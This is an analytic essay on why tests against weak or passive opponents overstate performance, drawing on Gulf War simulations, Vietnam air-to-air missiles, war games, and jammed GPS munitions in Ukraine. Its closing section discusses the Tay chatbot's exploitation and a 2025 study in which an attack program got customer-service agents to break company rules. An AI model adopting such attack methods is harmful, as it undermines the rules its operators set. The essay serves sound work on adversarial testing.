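It is tempting to ask how much of the victory was due to the weapons and how much to the Iraqis' mistakes. The simulated losses show why there is no answer. Take the four runs in which the Americans have all their advantages. Let p be 1 if the Iraqis have good positions and 0 if they don't, let w be 1 if they get a warning and 0 if they don't, and round "almost 50" to 50. Then

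American losses ≈ 2 + 3p + 45pw.

This formula only restates the four results, but it shows that nearly all the losses come from the last term, which is zero unless the Iraqis correct both errors. If they fix the warning first, that adds no losses, and fixing the positions then adds 48. In the other order, the positions add 3 and the warning adds 45. Neither order is more correct, so the missing warning can be credited with none of the American success or nearly all of it, depending on which error is fixed first.

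Likewise, the vehicles saved by American weapons and those saved by Iraqi mistakes can't be counted separately. With the Iraqi mistakes corrected, the Americans lose about 48 more vehicles than in the simulation of the real battle. Without American sights and air supremacy, they lose 38 more. Adding the two gives 86, which is more vehicles than the Americans had.

Biddle concluded that advanced weapons widen the gap between skilled and unskilled armies, but make much less difference when both sides are skilled. Someone who sees these weapons used only against an unskilled army sees their largest effect and may mistake it for the normal one.

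### The critics

Three replies appeared in 1997, and the *Commentary* answers them at length. Daryl Press argued that either better technology or better skill would have been enough for the Coalition without the other. His evidence for skill was the battle at the Burqan oil field, where Marines with older equipment beat off an Iraqi attack without loss. To show that technology was enough, he pointed to Wadi al Batin, where the Iraqis fought at close range and, he said, still couldn't get through the M1's armour.

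Biddle replied that Burqan was mostly a defensive battle, and defenders have often repelled attacks with few losses. The Coalition's remarkable achievement was to attack prepared positions repeatedly with hardly any losses. At Wadi al Batin the Iraqis were close but unskilled. At least 76 T-72s scored only four to eleven hits at point-blank range, yet the Iraqis still knocked out four M1s, which have thinner armour on the sides and rear.

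Press and Biddle were also explaining different things. Press wanted to know why the war was one-sided, and he considered the 1967 war one-sided too. Biddle wanted to know why losses were less than a tenth of those in 1967. Press could be right that either advantage alone would have won the war, but it wouldn't follow that either alone would have kept losses as low as they were in 1991.

Keaney (1997), in *The Linkage of Air and Ground Power in the Future of Conflict*, gave most of the credit to the air campaign. He argued that the bombing had left only isolated pockets of resistance and that 73 Easting was not typical. Biddle answered that the battle involved only about 100 of at least 1,200 armoured vehicles in the Iraqi blocking force, and that the fights against the rest went the same way. He agreed that air power mattered a great deal, because it had left tanks without crews. But he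 didn't accept that bombing had made the Iraqis incompetent, because they had fought about as badly against Iran, which posed no serious threat from the air.

In the third reply, *What the Gulf War Can (and Cannot) Tell Us*, Mahnken and Watts (1997) objected that Biddle had relied too heavily on a simulation of one short battle. They instead explained the outcome by "situation awareness", roughly how well each side knows what is going on around it. Biddle pointed out that the simulation took up about eight of his forty pages. He found their alternative too vague to test, and noted that the Iraqis had surprised the Coalition in both of the battles offered as illustrations and lost anyway. Situation awareness may well be part of what he called skill, as he more or less conceded. There was less to dispute about the quality of the opposition. Watts later wrote in *Clausewitzian Friction and Future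 War* (2004) that the Taliban, al-Qaeda and the Iraqis of 2003 were "not exactly first-rate military opponents".

### How far to trust the simulation

The strongest result, a loss of almost 50 American vehicles, needs the most careful interpretation. In Janus, every crew performs like an American crew unless the analysts build in a mistake. Biddle built in two, but the real Iraqis also shot badly, maintained their vehicles poorly and failed to coordinate their fire. Removing the two mistakes therefore left something close to an American-quality defence with Iraqi equipment. Biddle acknowledges this and says the Guard would have needed sweeping reforms to reach that standard. So the result doesn't mean that better digging and a working radio alone would have saved the brigade.

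The result also depends on what counts as a good position. Army analysts ran their own version in which the Iraqi tanks were dug in up to the turret but had no deeper hiding place. Their results were much closer to those obtained when one error was left uncorrected.

It is only partly reassuring that the simulation reproduced the real losses. The simulated tanks fired 477 rounds where the real ones had fired 125, partly because the program lacked data on the Army's best ammunition. Christenson and Zirkle also wrongly assumed that every Iraqi vehicle had its crew inside. A simulation can therefore produce the right losses even when some of the causes are wrong. The reported figures are also averages of only three runs each, which is few for a program that relies on chance.

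Another weakness is that both sides repeat their historical movements whatever else changes. Christenson and Zirkle admit that in clear weather American commanders would have called in aircraft and used smoke. McMaster told Biddle that he would have attacked the same way under the changed conditions, but this is one officer's view, given three years after he had won.

The mock battles in the Mojave are a useful check because both sides are real people who can change their plans. They support the same conclusion, since M1s do badly there against a skilled opponent with worse tanks. It seems safe to believe that a much better Iraqi defence would have raised American losses severalfold, though it would be unwise to trust any particular number.

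The simulations also corrected certain Iraqi mistakes without giving the Iraqis any new tactics, so they still fought the same battle in the same place. A stronger opponent might refuse that battle, and according to War on the Rocks, America's rivals spent the following years looking for weaknesses they could exploit by other means. Correcting an opponent's errors makes for a better test, but it can still underestimate an opponent who invents something new.

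### Using the method elsewhere

Testers can use this procedure on any system that has won too easily. They list the opponent's mistakes, recreate the encounter closely enough to reproduce the original result, then correct the mistakes and run it again.

The table shows why they shouldn't correct the errors only one at a time. Someone who corrected each of the two Iraqi errors separately would have seen American losses rise from two to five at most, and would have concluded that the regiment could handle a better enemy. Testing every combination soon becomes too much work, since ten errors can be combined in 1,024 ways. Starting with all the known errors corrected and then putting them back one at a time takes fewer tests. If the system struggles against the corrected opponent but wins easily once a particular error returns, its earlier easy win may have depended on that error.

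Suppose a red team of beginners gives up after an hour without getting past a chatbot's filter. The company might test the filter again with experts who have an hour, and then with beginners who have a month. Even if both teams failed, the company still wouldn't know what experts could do in a month.

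## Air-to-air missiles over Vietnam and the schools that played the enemy

Biddle corrected the Iraqis' mistakes in a computer simulation. More than twenty years earlier, the US Navy had done something similar with real aircraft. It had its own instructors fly as the enemy because its missiles had performed far worse over North Vietnam than in tests.

American fighters carried two main types of guided missile when they went to war in Vietnam in 1965. The Sidewinder homes in on the heat of a jet engine. The larger Sparrow homes in on radar waves that the fighter bounces off the target, so the crew has to keep the radar locked on until the missile arrives. The Navy and the Air Force both flew the F-4 Phantom, which the Navy had ordered to stop Soviet bombers before they reached its aircraft carriers. The early versions had no built-in gun because the Navy expected missiles to make close fights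 unnecessary.

### What the tests promised

Before the war, both services fired most of their test missiles at high-flying targets that held a steady course, as a formation of bombers would. They didn't worry much about enemy fighters, since no Soviet fighter had the fuel to escort a bomber to the United States. Based on test reports, they expected 71% of Sparrows and 68% of Sidewinders to hit.

Some of the tests produced hardly any evidence. When the Air Force evaluated its new F-4s in 1964, it planned 46 Sparrow shots but flew only 17 sorties and launched four missiles. The scoring equipment failed on all four. The evaluators fired no Sidewinders, yet they reported that the aircraft's air-to-air capability was "somewhat apparent".

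The Sidewinder had also done well in its first battle. CSBA, a defence research group in Washington, recounts that in September 1958 Taiwanese pilots shot down four Chinese MiG-17s with six Sidewinders. The MiGs were flying above them, out of reach of their guns, so the Taiwanese pointed their jets upward and fired at the exhausts. The 67% success rate was almost exactly the rate expected from the tests. But no American air-to-air missile had shot down an aircraft in combat before, so the Chinese pilots had had little chance to learn how to avoid one. A hard turn would often have been enough, because there was almost nowhere from which an early Sidewinder could hit a target turning into the attack at five times the force of gravity.

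### The record over North Vietnam

The main primary source is Naval Air Systems Command's *Report of the Air-to-Air Missile System Capability Review* (1969), usually called the Ault report after Captain Frank Ault, who led the review. Between June 1965 and September 1968, Navy and Air Force crews fired almost 600 missiles of all types and scored about one kill for every ten attempts. CSBA took its figures for the Sparrow alone from Red Baron, a military study of the war's air battles.

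| Period | Sparrow firing attempts | Kills | Kills per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1965 to October 1968 | 331 | 26 | 7.9% |
| December 1971 to January 1973 | 281 | 30 | 10.7% |
| Both periods | 612 | 56 | 9.2% |

The Sidewinder's rate over the whole war was 17.8%. Other counts differ slightly. *Why America's Mighty Military Doesn't Always Dominate the Battlefield*, a press article that CSBA reposted, lists 27 Sparrow hits from 340 launches in the first period, also 8%.

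These are rates per missile. Crews who had stopped trusting the Sparrow often fired two or even four at the same MiG, so their chance of bringing it down was better than one in ten. Even so, according to War on the Rocks, American pilots shot down only about two North Vietnamese aircraft for each one they lost, compared with ten to one in Korea.

### Failures that needed no enemy

Ault's team found that much of the gap between 71% and 9% appeared before the missiles left the United States, so a tougher opponent does not explain all of it. They compared Sparrows fired new from the factory, by Navy squadrons training at home, and in combat, and estimated how often each part of the shot went right at each stage.

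| What has to go right | New from the factory | Squadrons at home | Combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar and missile guidance both work | 72% | 37% | 34% |
| Rocket motor fires | 98% | 87% | 75% |
| Crew makes no error | 99% | 96% | 68% |
| Fuse works | 81% | 73% | 74% |
| All of these | 57% | 23% | 13% |

The last row is the product of the rows above it. The Sparrow's success rate fell from 57% to 23% between the factory and the practice range, even though nobody was trying to defeat it. It fell further in combat, to 13%, and crew errors caused more than half of that drop. If crews in combat had made no more errors than crews at home, about 18% of the shots would have succeeded.

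This breakdown is rough because the three columns come from different sets of firings. For the combat firings, the team also couldn't distinguish a failed missile from a failed radar, so the first row combines the two. Still, the Sparrow would very probably have fallen short of expectations against almost any opponent.

Maintenance explains much of this, and North Vietnam caused none of the problems involved. Carrier fighters flew with their missiles many times before firing one, and each takeoff and landing shook the electronics. Loading crews handled missiles much as they handled bombs, and Naval Air Systems Command observed that "missiles treated like bombs frequently perform like bombs". A broken guidance unit took 270 to 296 days to return from repair. The Sparrow's motor also failed to fire in a quarter of combat attempts, mainly because engineers had adapted a missile meant for a launching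 rail to a launcher that threw it clear of the aircraft.

### Failures that the enemy caused or exploited

The most direct difference between the North Vietnamese pilots and the test targets was that the pilots turned. The F-4's computer calculated firing ranges for a large bomber flying straight at high altitude. In a hard-turning fight, the nearest and furthest distances from which a Sparrow could hit might be only 500 feet apart, and the crew had to judge them by eye. The missile also took about five seconds to launch after the crew decided to fire. Between 1965 and 1968, crews fired over a third of their Sparrows and almost half of their Sidewinders from positions where the missile couldn't be expected to hit.

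MiG pilots quickly learned to counter the F-4 by flying low, because its radar could pick out a bomber at 40,000 feet but had trouble finding a small fighter against the ground. In May 1967 one Air Force wing reported that it had missed at least seven kills in ten days because it had no weapon that worked at short range below 2,000 feet. Its mechanics hung gun pods under some of the F-4s, and on 14 May the crews shot down two MiG-17s with them. Major James Hargrove, who scored one of the kills, thought the MiG's pilot would have flown differently had he known about the gun, and joked that the North Vietnamese would be holding a tactics meeting that night. The gun's first success, like the Sidewinder's in 1958, was therefore a poor guide to how well it would work once the enemy adapted.

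American rules on identifying targets forced fights into close range, where the MiGs were at their best. In a head-on approach, a crew could in principle fire a Sparrow from more than 20 nautical miles away. But the sky over North Vietnam was full of American aircraft, and most crews couldn't reliably tell them from MiGs on radar. Navy crews generally needed two independent confirmations that a distant target was hostile, or an order from a control ship. Air Force rules were somewhat looser, but crews were nervous about using them. On one mission, controllers declared a target hostile and an F-4 crew locked on to it, but the pilot insisted on seeing it first. It turned out to be a group of Navy F-4s. Only two of the Sparrow's 56 kills came from beyond visual range.

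Poor training had a similar effect. If F-4 crews had practised dogfighting at all, it was usually against other F-4s. A MiG-17 weighed about 13,000 pounds to the F-4's 42,000, was a little over half as long and turned much more tightly. It also left no smoke trail, while the F-4's two engines left a very visible one. Some crews fired their first live missile in combat. Experience did not make up for the lack of suitable practice. When veteran Navy pilots flew mock fights on an instrumented range in California, they took about half of their simulated shots outside the missile's firing limits.

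The Air Force discouraged realistic practice because it feared accidents. It also limited crews to 100 missions unless they volunteered for more, so it constantly needed new ones. It brought in pilots who had little or no fighter experience and gave them six months to learn all of the F-4's roles.

So the adversary was directly responsible for the turning and low flying. The rules and training were American weaknesses, but a passive target would never have exposed them. The bad motors and worn electronics would have failed against any target.

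### Topgun

By early 1968 the Navy was doing so badly in air combat that its senior admiral wanted an explanation. Captain Frank Ault, who led the investigation, set up five teams to follow the missiles from the factory to the moment of firing. He had hoped to find a few crucial faults but found a "virtual jungle of problems". While the teams worked, from August to November, the Navy fired another 12 Sparrows in combat and hit nothing. Both of its kills in that period were with Sidewinders.

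The final report contained 242 recommendations. Most were about things like spare parts, test equipment, manuals and contracts. One of the two that became famous was for practice ranges with instruments that record where each aircraft was when its pilot "fired", so that nobody could argue about who had won. The other was for an advanced fighter school at Miramar, near San Diego, which became Topgun.

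Topgun's instructors flew aircraft similar in size and appearance to the MiG-17 and MiG-21, and they used the enemy's tactics. A student who tried to out-turn one of them would lose, but would survive and could then try something else. The first class graduated in April 1969. By mid-1972, more than 200 graduates had returned to squadrons where they could teach others, including every F-4 squadron in the Pacific.

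### How much of the improvement was due to the school

The United States stopped bombing North Vietnam in late 1968 and resumed on a large scale in the spring of 1972. During the pause the Navy set up Topgun, while the Air Force had no comparable school, so comparing the two services gives a rough natural experiment. According to the usual account, the Navy's kills per loss rose from about 2.4 to about 12, while the Air Force's stayed at around 2.

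The Navy's later figure is right, since CSBA counts 24 kills for two losses between January 1972 and January 1973. The earlier figure is less certain. Navy fighters shot down nine MiGs in the last 13 months before the pause, but CSBA gives their losses as six in its main text and three in a footnote, so the ratio was either 1.5 or 3 to 1. The Navy's F-4s alone did worse, with three kills for six losses.

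Using those 13 months as the baseline also tends to exaggerate the school's effect. Poor results in that period prompted Ault's review, and unusually poor results tend to be followed by better ones even without a new school.

The numbers are small too. With two more losses in 1972, the ratio would have been 6 to 1. If the Navy's true odds never changed and each kill or loss was independent of the others, luck would produce an improvement at least as large as the real one roughly 2% of the time if the Navy lost six fighters in the first period, and 17% of the time if it lost three. Both counts have been published, and the improvement is either fairly convincing or not convincing at all, depending on which is correct.

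The most serious problem is that the missile had also changed. Navy crews scored 23 of their 24 kills with a new Sidewinder, the AIM-9G, firing only about 50 of them, a success rate of 46%. Better training can't easily explain all of that. Almost half of the early Sidewinder shots were fired outside the missile's limits. If perfect training had moved all of those shots to a good position, the old success rate of about 18% would have roughly doubled, to 35%. The rest of the improvement probably came from a better missile, or from pilots reaching positions that were much better than acceptable.

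The Air Force had no such missile. It relied on the Sparrow and scored 29 of the Sparrow's 30 kills in the second period. By then the services had a version modified for dogfights, yet the Sparrow's success rate rose only from 7.9% to 10.7%, a difference that could easily be chance. About two thirds of the Sparrows that both services fired in those years malfunctioned. A school for Air Force pilots would not have prevented those malfunctions, so the Air Force's poor record is weak evidence of what it lost by not having one.

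Other differences between the services could have widened or narrowed the gap in their results. The Navy flew from carriers off the coast and the Air Force mostly from Thailand, so they fought over different areas and perhaps against different pilots. The Air Force's rapid turnover of crews would have hurt its results even with the same missiles. But about eight of its F-4s carried a device called Combat Tree, which could detect MiGs' identification signals from up to 60 nautical miles away. That should have narrowed the gap.

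CSBA gives Topgun "the lion's share of the credit" for the Navy's improvement, which seems too confident. The school very probably helped, since crew error was the largest new source of failure in combat and practice against a different type of aircraft addressed it directly. But the school's effect is hard to separate from the missile's, because a good missile is more useful to a crew that knows where to fire it from. Comparing graduates with other pilots in the same squadrons would be more informative than comparing the services, though it would have its own bias if squadrons sent their best crews to the school.

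### Red Flag and the National Training Center

After the war many Air Force leaders looked to new technology, above all the F-15 fighter. *The Revolt of the Majors* (Michel, 2006) describes how younger pilots who had fought around Hanoi pressed for realistic training instead. The Air Force formed "Aggressor" squadrons, which flew small F-5 fighters using Soviet tactics. In 1975 it began Red Flag, a regular exercise in Nevada in which formations of different aircraft attack defended targets. It was meant to give new crews something like their first ten combat missions, the most dangerous ones, in a place where they could survive their mistakes.

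In the 1991 Gulf War, F-15 pilots made 24 kills with 67 Sparrows, a rate of 36%, almost four times the rate in Vietnam. They had trained for years against the Aggressors, but they also had a much more reliable Sparrow, a radar that could find targets near the ground, and airborne control posts that told them where the enemy was. The count of 67 comes from supply records and may include missiles that were never fired in combat, and a press article that CSBA reposted gives a hit rate of 51%. The opponent was again Iraq, so neither rate shows how well the Sparrow would work against a stronger air force.

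The National Training Center, where the Army's resident opposing force regularly beats visiting M1 units, opened in the early 1980s. The two sides fire lasers instead of shells, and sensors on the vehicles register the hits. The residents know the ground, and because they fight one visiting unit after another, they see the same mistakes repeatedly and learn to exploit them. They have often already beaten the plan that a visiting unit considers its best.

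A resident opposing force corrects several of the weaknesses that make a test opponent too easy, because it is skilled, tries hard and adapts. Companies that hire red teams to attack their AI models want much the same qualities. But an opposing force can only imitate the enemy its planners know about. If they have misunderstood that enemy's tactics, visiting units train well but for the wrong opponent. A unit's record of wins and losses in the desert is also a poor forecast of how it would do in a war, since few real enemies have fought so often on the same ground. The Army learns more from the review after each battle, when the unit goes through what happened and why, than from that record.

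### Millennium Challenge 2002

A strong opponent is useful only if the organisers let it win. In the summer of 2002 the US military spent about $250 million on Millennium Challenge, a war game that combined computer simulation with troops in the field to test new ideas about fast, information-rich warfare. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy, a Middle Eastern state that faced an American fleet in the Persian Gulf.

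Van Riper sent orders by motorcycle courier so the Americans couldn't intercept them. When he received an ultimatum, he attacked first, with a mass of cruise missiles and small boats. In the simulation he sank 16 American ships, including an aircraft carrier.

The organisers refloated the fleet and continued the exercise. They told Van Riper's side to switch on its air-defence radars, which made them easy to destroy, and forbade it to shoot at aircraft bringing in American troops. Van Riper stepped aside as commander and complained publicly that the organisers had scripted the result. Joint Forces Command, which ran the exercise, denied this. General Peter Pace, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, defended the restart by asking what good it would do to leave a "dead" force idle for the remaining 13 days.

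Pace had a point about the restart, since thousands of people had gathered for the exercise and there was a lot left to practise after the first attack. Refloating the ships doesn't erase what the attack revealed, as long as everyone still counts it as a defeat. The later restrictions are harder to defend. An exercise in which the enemy has to expose his radars can show whether the American forces could coordinate a landing, but not that their new ideas work against an enemy who is free to refuse. The command later conceded in its own report that the limits on Van Riper's side had scripted the outcome.

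## Guided shells in Ukraine before and after Russian jamming

Good results in combat can mislead, even though combat looks like a better test of a weapon than any exercise because nobody can order a real enemy to switch on his radars. The American Excalibur artillery shell had done well in combat since 2007 and did well again when Ukrainian gunners began firing it at Russian forces in 2022, but they had almost stopped using it by the end of 2023.

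### How the shell finds its target

Excalibur is a 155-millimetre shell with fins that steer it as it glides towards target coordinates loaded by the crew before firing. It tracks its position using Global Positioning System (GPS) satellite signals and an inertial unit, a set of sensors that measure how the shell speeds up and turns. The inertial unit needs no outside signal, but its errors build up, so the shell uses GPS to correct them.

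Four years before the shell's first combat use, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, DOT&E, described what jamming might do to it. According to its *Excalibur Family of Artillery Projectiles*, the Army expected the inertial unit to carry the shell to its target if there were jammers nearby. But if jamming kept the shell from ever picking up GPS, it would fly on like an ordinary shell and might endanger friendly troops.

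### A good record against opponents who could not jam

The Army sent the first version of the shell to Iraq in April 2007, before anyone had thoroughly evaluated the effect of jamming, as DOT&E noted at the time. By October 2010, according to DOT&E's *Excalibur*, American units had fired 87 of the shells in Iraq and 115 in Afghanistan. In both countries 87% worked properly, and those in Iraq reportedly landed within 10 metres of the aim point. But the insurgents in both countries had little or no GPS jamming equipment.

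The Army had considered jamming. In 2008 DOT&E's *Excalibur XM982 Precision Engagement Projectiles* warned of "significant risk" that no version would perform as required under jamming, and the contractor redesigned the antennas and software. In early 2014 the Army tested a newer version at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. DOT&E's *Excalibur Increment 1b M982E1* reports that this version was accurate enough "irrespective of the presence or absence of GPS jamming". The median miss was 2 metres, within the Army's limit of 10.

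The testers did jam the shell, and it passed. DOT&E's public summaries don't give the number or strength of the jammers. The 2008 summary mentions "accredited" jamming threats, which suggests testers worked from an approved list of enemy equipment. If so, this was close to a static test. Nobody at Yuma had months to watch the shells land and rearrange the jammers until the shells started missing.

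### Two accounts of the fall

The most quoted figures come from Daniel Patt, a fellow at the Hudson Institute. Patt (2024), in *Statement of Dr. Daniel Patt*, told a House subcommittee that Excalibur shells hit their targets 70% of the time when Ukraine first used them, but only 6% of the time after six weeks. He mentioned the shell as one example while arguing that the Pentagon should update its software faster. A footnote credits the figures to Jack Watling, a land-warfare researcher at RUSI, but Patt doesn't give dates, the number of shells or a definition of a hit.

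In May 2024 The Washington Post described confidential assessments in which Ukraine's military command put the guided shells' hit rate above 50% in early 2023 and below 10% several months later, and blamed Russian jamming. The figures were based on reports from people who had watched the shells land. The command also cautioned that crews fired far fewer shells towards the end, and that nobody saw where many of those later shells fell.

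Unobserved shells make the "below 10%" hit rate less exact than it looks. Suppose observers saw half of the late shells land, and 8% of those hit. The true rate for all the late shells could be anywhere from 4%, if every unseen shell missed, to 54%, if every one hit, though neither extreme is likely.

The two accounts disagree mainly about how fast the hit rate fell, since 70% is "above 50%" and 6% is "below 10%". The Kyiv Independent's *The Invisible War* reports that Excalibur arrived in March 2022 and suddenly started missing in March 2023. If those dates are right, Patt's six weeks can't run from the shell's first use. They more plausibly run from the start of serious jamming to the lowest hit rate. The Ukrainian figure for early 2023 may already include some weeks of jamming, which would explain why it starts lower. Watling may have drawn on some of the same Ukrainian data, so the two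 accounts shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other.

GPS jamming may not be the whole explanation either. The Economist's *Electronic warfare* (2023) says Russia was more likely disrupting the radar fuze, which tells the shell when to explode. The Washington Post reports that guided shells from other Western countries also became less effective, including some that don't use GPS, and that nobody knows why. Fuze jamming could explain this if those shells also had radar fuzes.

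### From first success to abandonment

Russia's advantage in jamming made little difference in the first months of the war. Army Times' *In a world of drones, Ukraine's artillerymen rushed to defend Kharkiv* (2024) recounts how Ukrainian gunners used Excalibur to destroy important Russian positions. These strikes gave the Russians plenty of chances to see what the shell could do. As with the Iskander missile, outsiders know little about what Russian engineers then changed.

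Russia already had the jammers it needed. It had been developing new ones since 2009, and many of the operators had gained experience in Syria. Once the front line stopped moving, Russia could place its equipment where it was most useful, with one large system about every 10 km. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, wrote in November 2023 that in some sectors the parts of this network "constantly change their location".

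A GPS signal is easy to drown out because it has travelled about 20,000 km. RUSI's *Jamming JDAM* gives figures for the Zhitel, a Russian jammer that already covered the GPS frequencies. Engineers measure radio power in decibels, a scale on which every 10 steps multiply the power by ten. The GPS signal arrives at about −127. The Zhitel transmits at up to 10 kilowatts, which is +70 on the same scale, and its signal loses up to 126 decibels over its full range of 30 km:

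70 − 126 = −56.

Even at 30 km, the jammer's signal is 71 decibels above the GPS signal, or more than ten million times as strong, if nothing blocks it.

Military GPS signals are encrypted, which helps a receiver reject fake signals but doesn't help it pick up real ones through heavy jamming. A better receiver can block signals from the jammer's direction and use satellites elsewhere in the sky, since it needs only four. The enemy can respond by placing jammers on several sides. Protection that works against one jammer may therefore fail against three of the same type, so a tester has to guess how many jammers the enemy will use and where.

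Ukrainian gunners had largely abandoned Excalibur before the United States stopped supplying it in late 2023. Each shell needed time-consuming calculations and programming, which were hardly worthwhile if the shell was going to miss. William LaPlante, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer at the time, said of another weapon that soldiers in a desperate fight will "try it three times and then they just throw it aside". Once soldiers stop using a weapon, little new data is collected, and nobody finds out whether it would work again after a fix or after the jammers move away.

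### Guided bombs with the same weakness

JDAM is a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a guided one, using GPS and an inertial unit as Excalibur does. RUSI puts its accuracy at 5 metres or better with GPS and 30 metres without. JDAM was first used in combat in 1999, in NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia. Ukraine began using a longer-range version in February 2023, to Russia's surprise, but within weeks bombs were missing by 20 metres to more than a kilometre. Leaked American documents suggested that jamming might have caused four of nine strikes to miss.

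The bomb's 30-metre accuracy on its inertial unit alone probably assumes that it has an exact position when it leaves the aircraft. Heavy jamming can prevent that too, which could explain misses of a kilometre. The American fix supports this explanation, because it made sure that the bomb had a good GPS signal before release.

Ukraine received the improved bombs in May 2023. Russia stepped up its jamming over the summer, and the hit rate fell to its lowest point in July. The rate was still above 60% for much of the year, and Ukraine kept using JDAM. RUSI's study of the Iskander warns that percentages lead readers to expect the same odds every time. The warning applies to the 60% figure too, because the odds were worse in July.

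The GBU-39, a smaller guided bomb, allows a closer comparison because Ukraine used it in two ways. Nearly 90% of those dropped from aircraft hit their targets. American and Swedish engineers also attached the bomb to a rocket for launch from the ground, but this version, called GLSDB, did badly. According to the Ukrainian documents, the bomb resists jamming because it is small, but both versions carry the same bomb, so size can't explain why only one of them worked. LaPlante said an adapted weapon had failed because of jamming and other tactical and logistical problems, and experts took him to mean GLSDB. A good result with one launch method didn't carry over to another, even against the same opponent.

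### What the fixes restored

JDAM's partial recovery shows that lost accuracy can be partly regained. Excalibur may also have recovered for a while. In July 2023 The Economist quoted a Western official as saying it was hitting its targets again. The Ukrainian assessments deserve more weight because they are later and come from the army that was firing the shells. Any recovery was too short or too small to change the gunners' minds.

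Ukraine could also attack the jammers. A powerful jammer reveals its position whenever it transmits, and Russia had to pull many of its best ones further back, which left gaps in the jamming. Ukrainian crews have sometimes destroyed a known jammer with drones before firing guided rockets from HIMARS, an American truck-mounted launcher. UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Drone Strike Puts Rare $10M Russian R-330 Zhitel EW Vehicle Out* counts only 23 Zhitel jammers that Ukraine has visually confirmed destroyed since 2022. In May 2024 the US Air Force announced a contract for a JDAM attachment that homes in on jammers, according to an article quoted on the blog Isegoria.

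These methods restore accuracy, but if a drone crew has to destroy a jammer before each rocket strike, the rocket's hit rate partly measures the crew's work.

Boeing and Saab, which make GLSDB, have since modified it to resist jamming. In Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Shell shock* (2025), a Ukrainian expert predicted that Russia would learn to deal with the new version within a few months. General improvements to American equipment take longer. DOT&E's *Global Positioning System (GPS) Enterprise* reports that the US military was still testing new GPS receivers, on a drone, in September 2025.

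### How long a combat result stays valid

Patt told Congress that a new weapon in Ukraine is at its best for only about two weeks before countermeasures appear. That period varied much more among the weapons described here than his estimate suggests.

| Weapon | Arrival in Ukraine | How long the early results lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Excalibur shell | March 2022 | About a year |
| Guided HIMARS rocket | 2022 | About a year |
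| JDAM bomb | February 2023 | A few weeks |
| GBU-39 bomb, dropped from aircraft | November 2023 | At least until the assessments ended in April 2024 |
| GLSDB, the same bomb launched from the ground | By April 2024 | It did badly from the start |

JDAM may have declined so quickly because Russia had started countering GPS guidance before the bomb arrived. By February 2023, Russia had spent a year facing other GPS-guided weapons and was building up its jammers along a static front. The GBU-39 doesn't fit this explanation well, since it also uses GPS and arrived even later. But its 90% hit rate covered six months at most, and Ukrainian officials expected the weapons that were working then to slump within a year.

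Contact with a capable opponent makes combat results outdated much more than the passing of time does. Excalibur's record from 2007 to 2010 may still be a fair guide to how it performs against enemies who can't jam GPS, and its failure against Russia doesn't mean it will fail against everyone. India fired Excaliburs in its 2025 conflict with Pakistan and then arranged to buy more. A hit rate from combat is therefore much more useful if it comes with the date the shots were fired and the date the weapon was first used against an enemy able to respond.

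How quickly the weapon's owner can respond also matters. Patt reported that Ukrainian units able to reprogram their own drones had an "efficiency" of about 50%, while those that had to wait for a manufacturer struggled to reach 20%. Units with their own programmers may be better in other ways, so faster updates probably don't explain the whole difference.

Claims that an enemy can't do something go out of date in the same way. In July 2023 The Economist reported that Russian jamming vehicles seemed unable to block Starlink, the satellite internet service on which Ukraine's army relies. Starlink is harder to jam than most drone controls because it works at higher frequencies. The report may well have been right when it came out, but in June 2026 Euromaidan Press' *Russians deploy massive, $1.5M Starlink jammers, Ukrainians are blowing them up* described Russian equipment built to jam Starlink.

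## Records built on ordinary users and ordinary opponents: the Tay chatbot and Go programs

Excalibur's good early record came against opponents who could hardly jam it. Many AI systems built their records under even milder conditions, because nearly everyone who uses a chatbot wants it to work. Such a record can cover thousands or millions of uses, enough to support a firm statistical conclusion about further use of the same kind.

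### What 10,000 uses without a failure prove

Suppose that each use of a system fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n uses all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. At the usual 95% confidence level, the highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

After 10,000 uses without a failure, the failure rate is probably below 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

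This assumes that the uses are independent and that someone would have noticed a failure. If 100 people each ask much the same thing 100 times, the record provides little more evidence than 100 independent uses, and the limit is closer to 3%. If staff notice only one failure in ten, the limit for 10,000 uses rises to 0.3%.

It also assumes that future users will send the same mix of inputs, and an attacker won't. Suppose an attacker makes no input more than k times as common as it is in ordinary use. The attacker's success rate is then at most k times the ordinary failure rate, so the limit becomes

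k × 3/n.

With 10,000 clean uses and k = 100, the limit is 3%. At a k of about 3,300 the limit reaches 100%, and the record provides no information about the attacker. If ordinary users send a particular input once in a million uses, an attacker who sends it every time has a k of a million.

Some of a company's 10,000 users may have been attackers, but the company seldom knows how many, or how skilled they were. If 1% were attackers, the record includes 100 failed attacks, and the upper limit on the success rate of such attacks is again 3%. If only 0.1% were, the record includes ten failed attacks, which is compatible with a success rate as high as 26%.

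### Tay

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot meant to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. Two days later Peter Lee, the company's head of research, apologised for its "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets", as Vanian reported in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (2016).

According to Lee's post, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, Tay's developers built in a lot of filtering, ran extensive studies with diverse groups of users and stress-tested the chatbot under a variety of conditions. Once they were comfortable with how it dealt with people, they put it on Twitter, hoping that more conversation would improve it. Within 24 hours, a group of users had coordinated an attack that exploited a vulnerability in Tay. Microsoft said it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one.

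According to Lee, Microsoft stress-tested Tay "to make interacting with Tay a positive experience". Testers with that aim look for conversations that go badly for a well-meaning user. Their results may have been a fair guide to how Tay would behave with the young people it was meant for, but Twitter also exposed it to people who wanted it to misbehave and could share their methods. Lee didn't say how many testers tried to abuse Tay or how hard they tried, so it is unclear whether Microsoft used too few hostile testers or had enough and they missed the flaw.

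*Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (2025) compared the two kinds of user directly. It tested customer-service agents, AI models that must follow a company's rules when they handle requests. Some simulated customers had no particular strategy, while others were run by CRAFT, an attack program that used the company's rules to plan how to get the agent to break them. Some defences worked better than others against the customers with no strategy, but these differences mostly disappeared against CRAFT, which got past even the best defence more than 80% of the time when given four tries. A company that chose its defence by testing it on customers with no strategy would have gained little protection against an attacker like CRAFT.

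### A program that no human could beat

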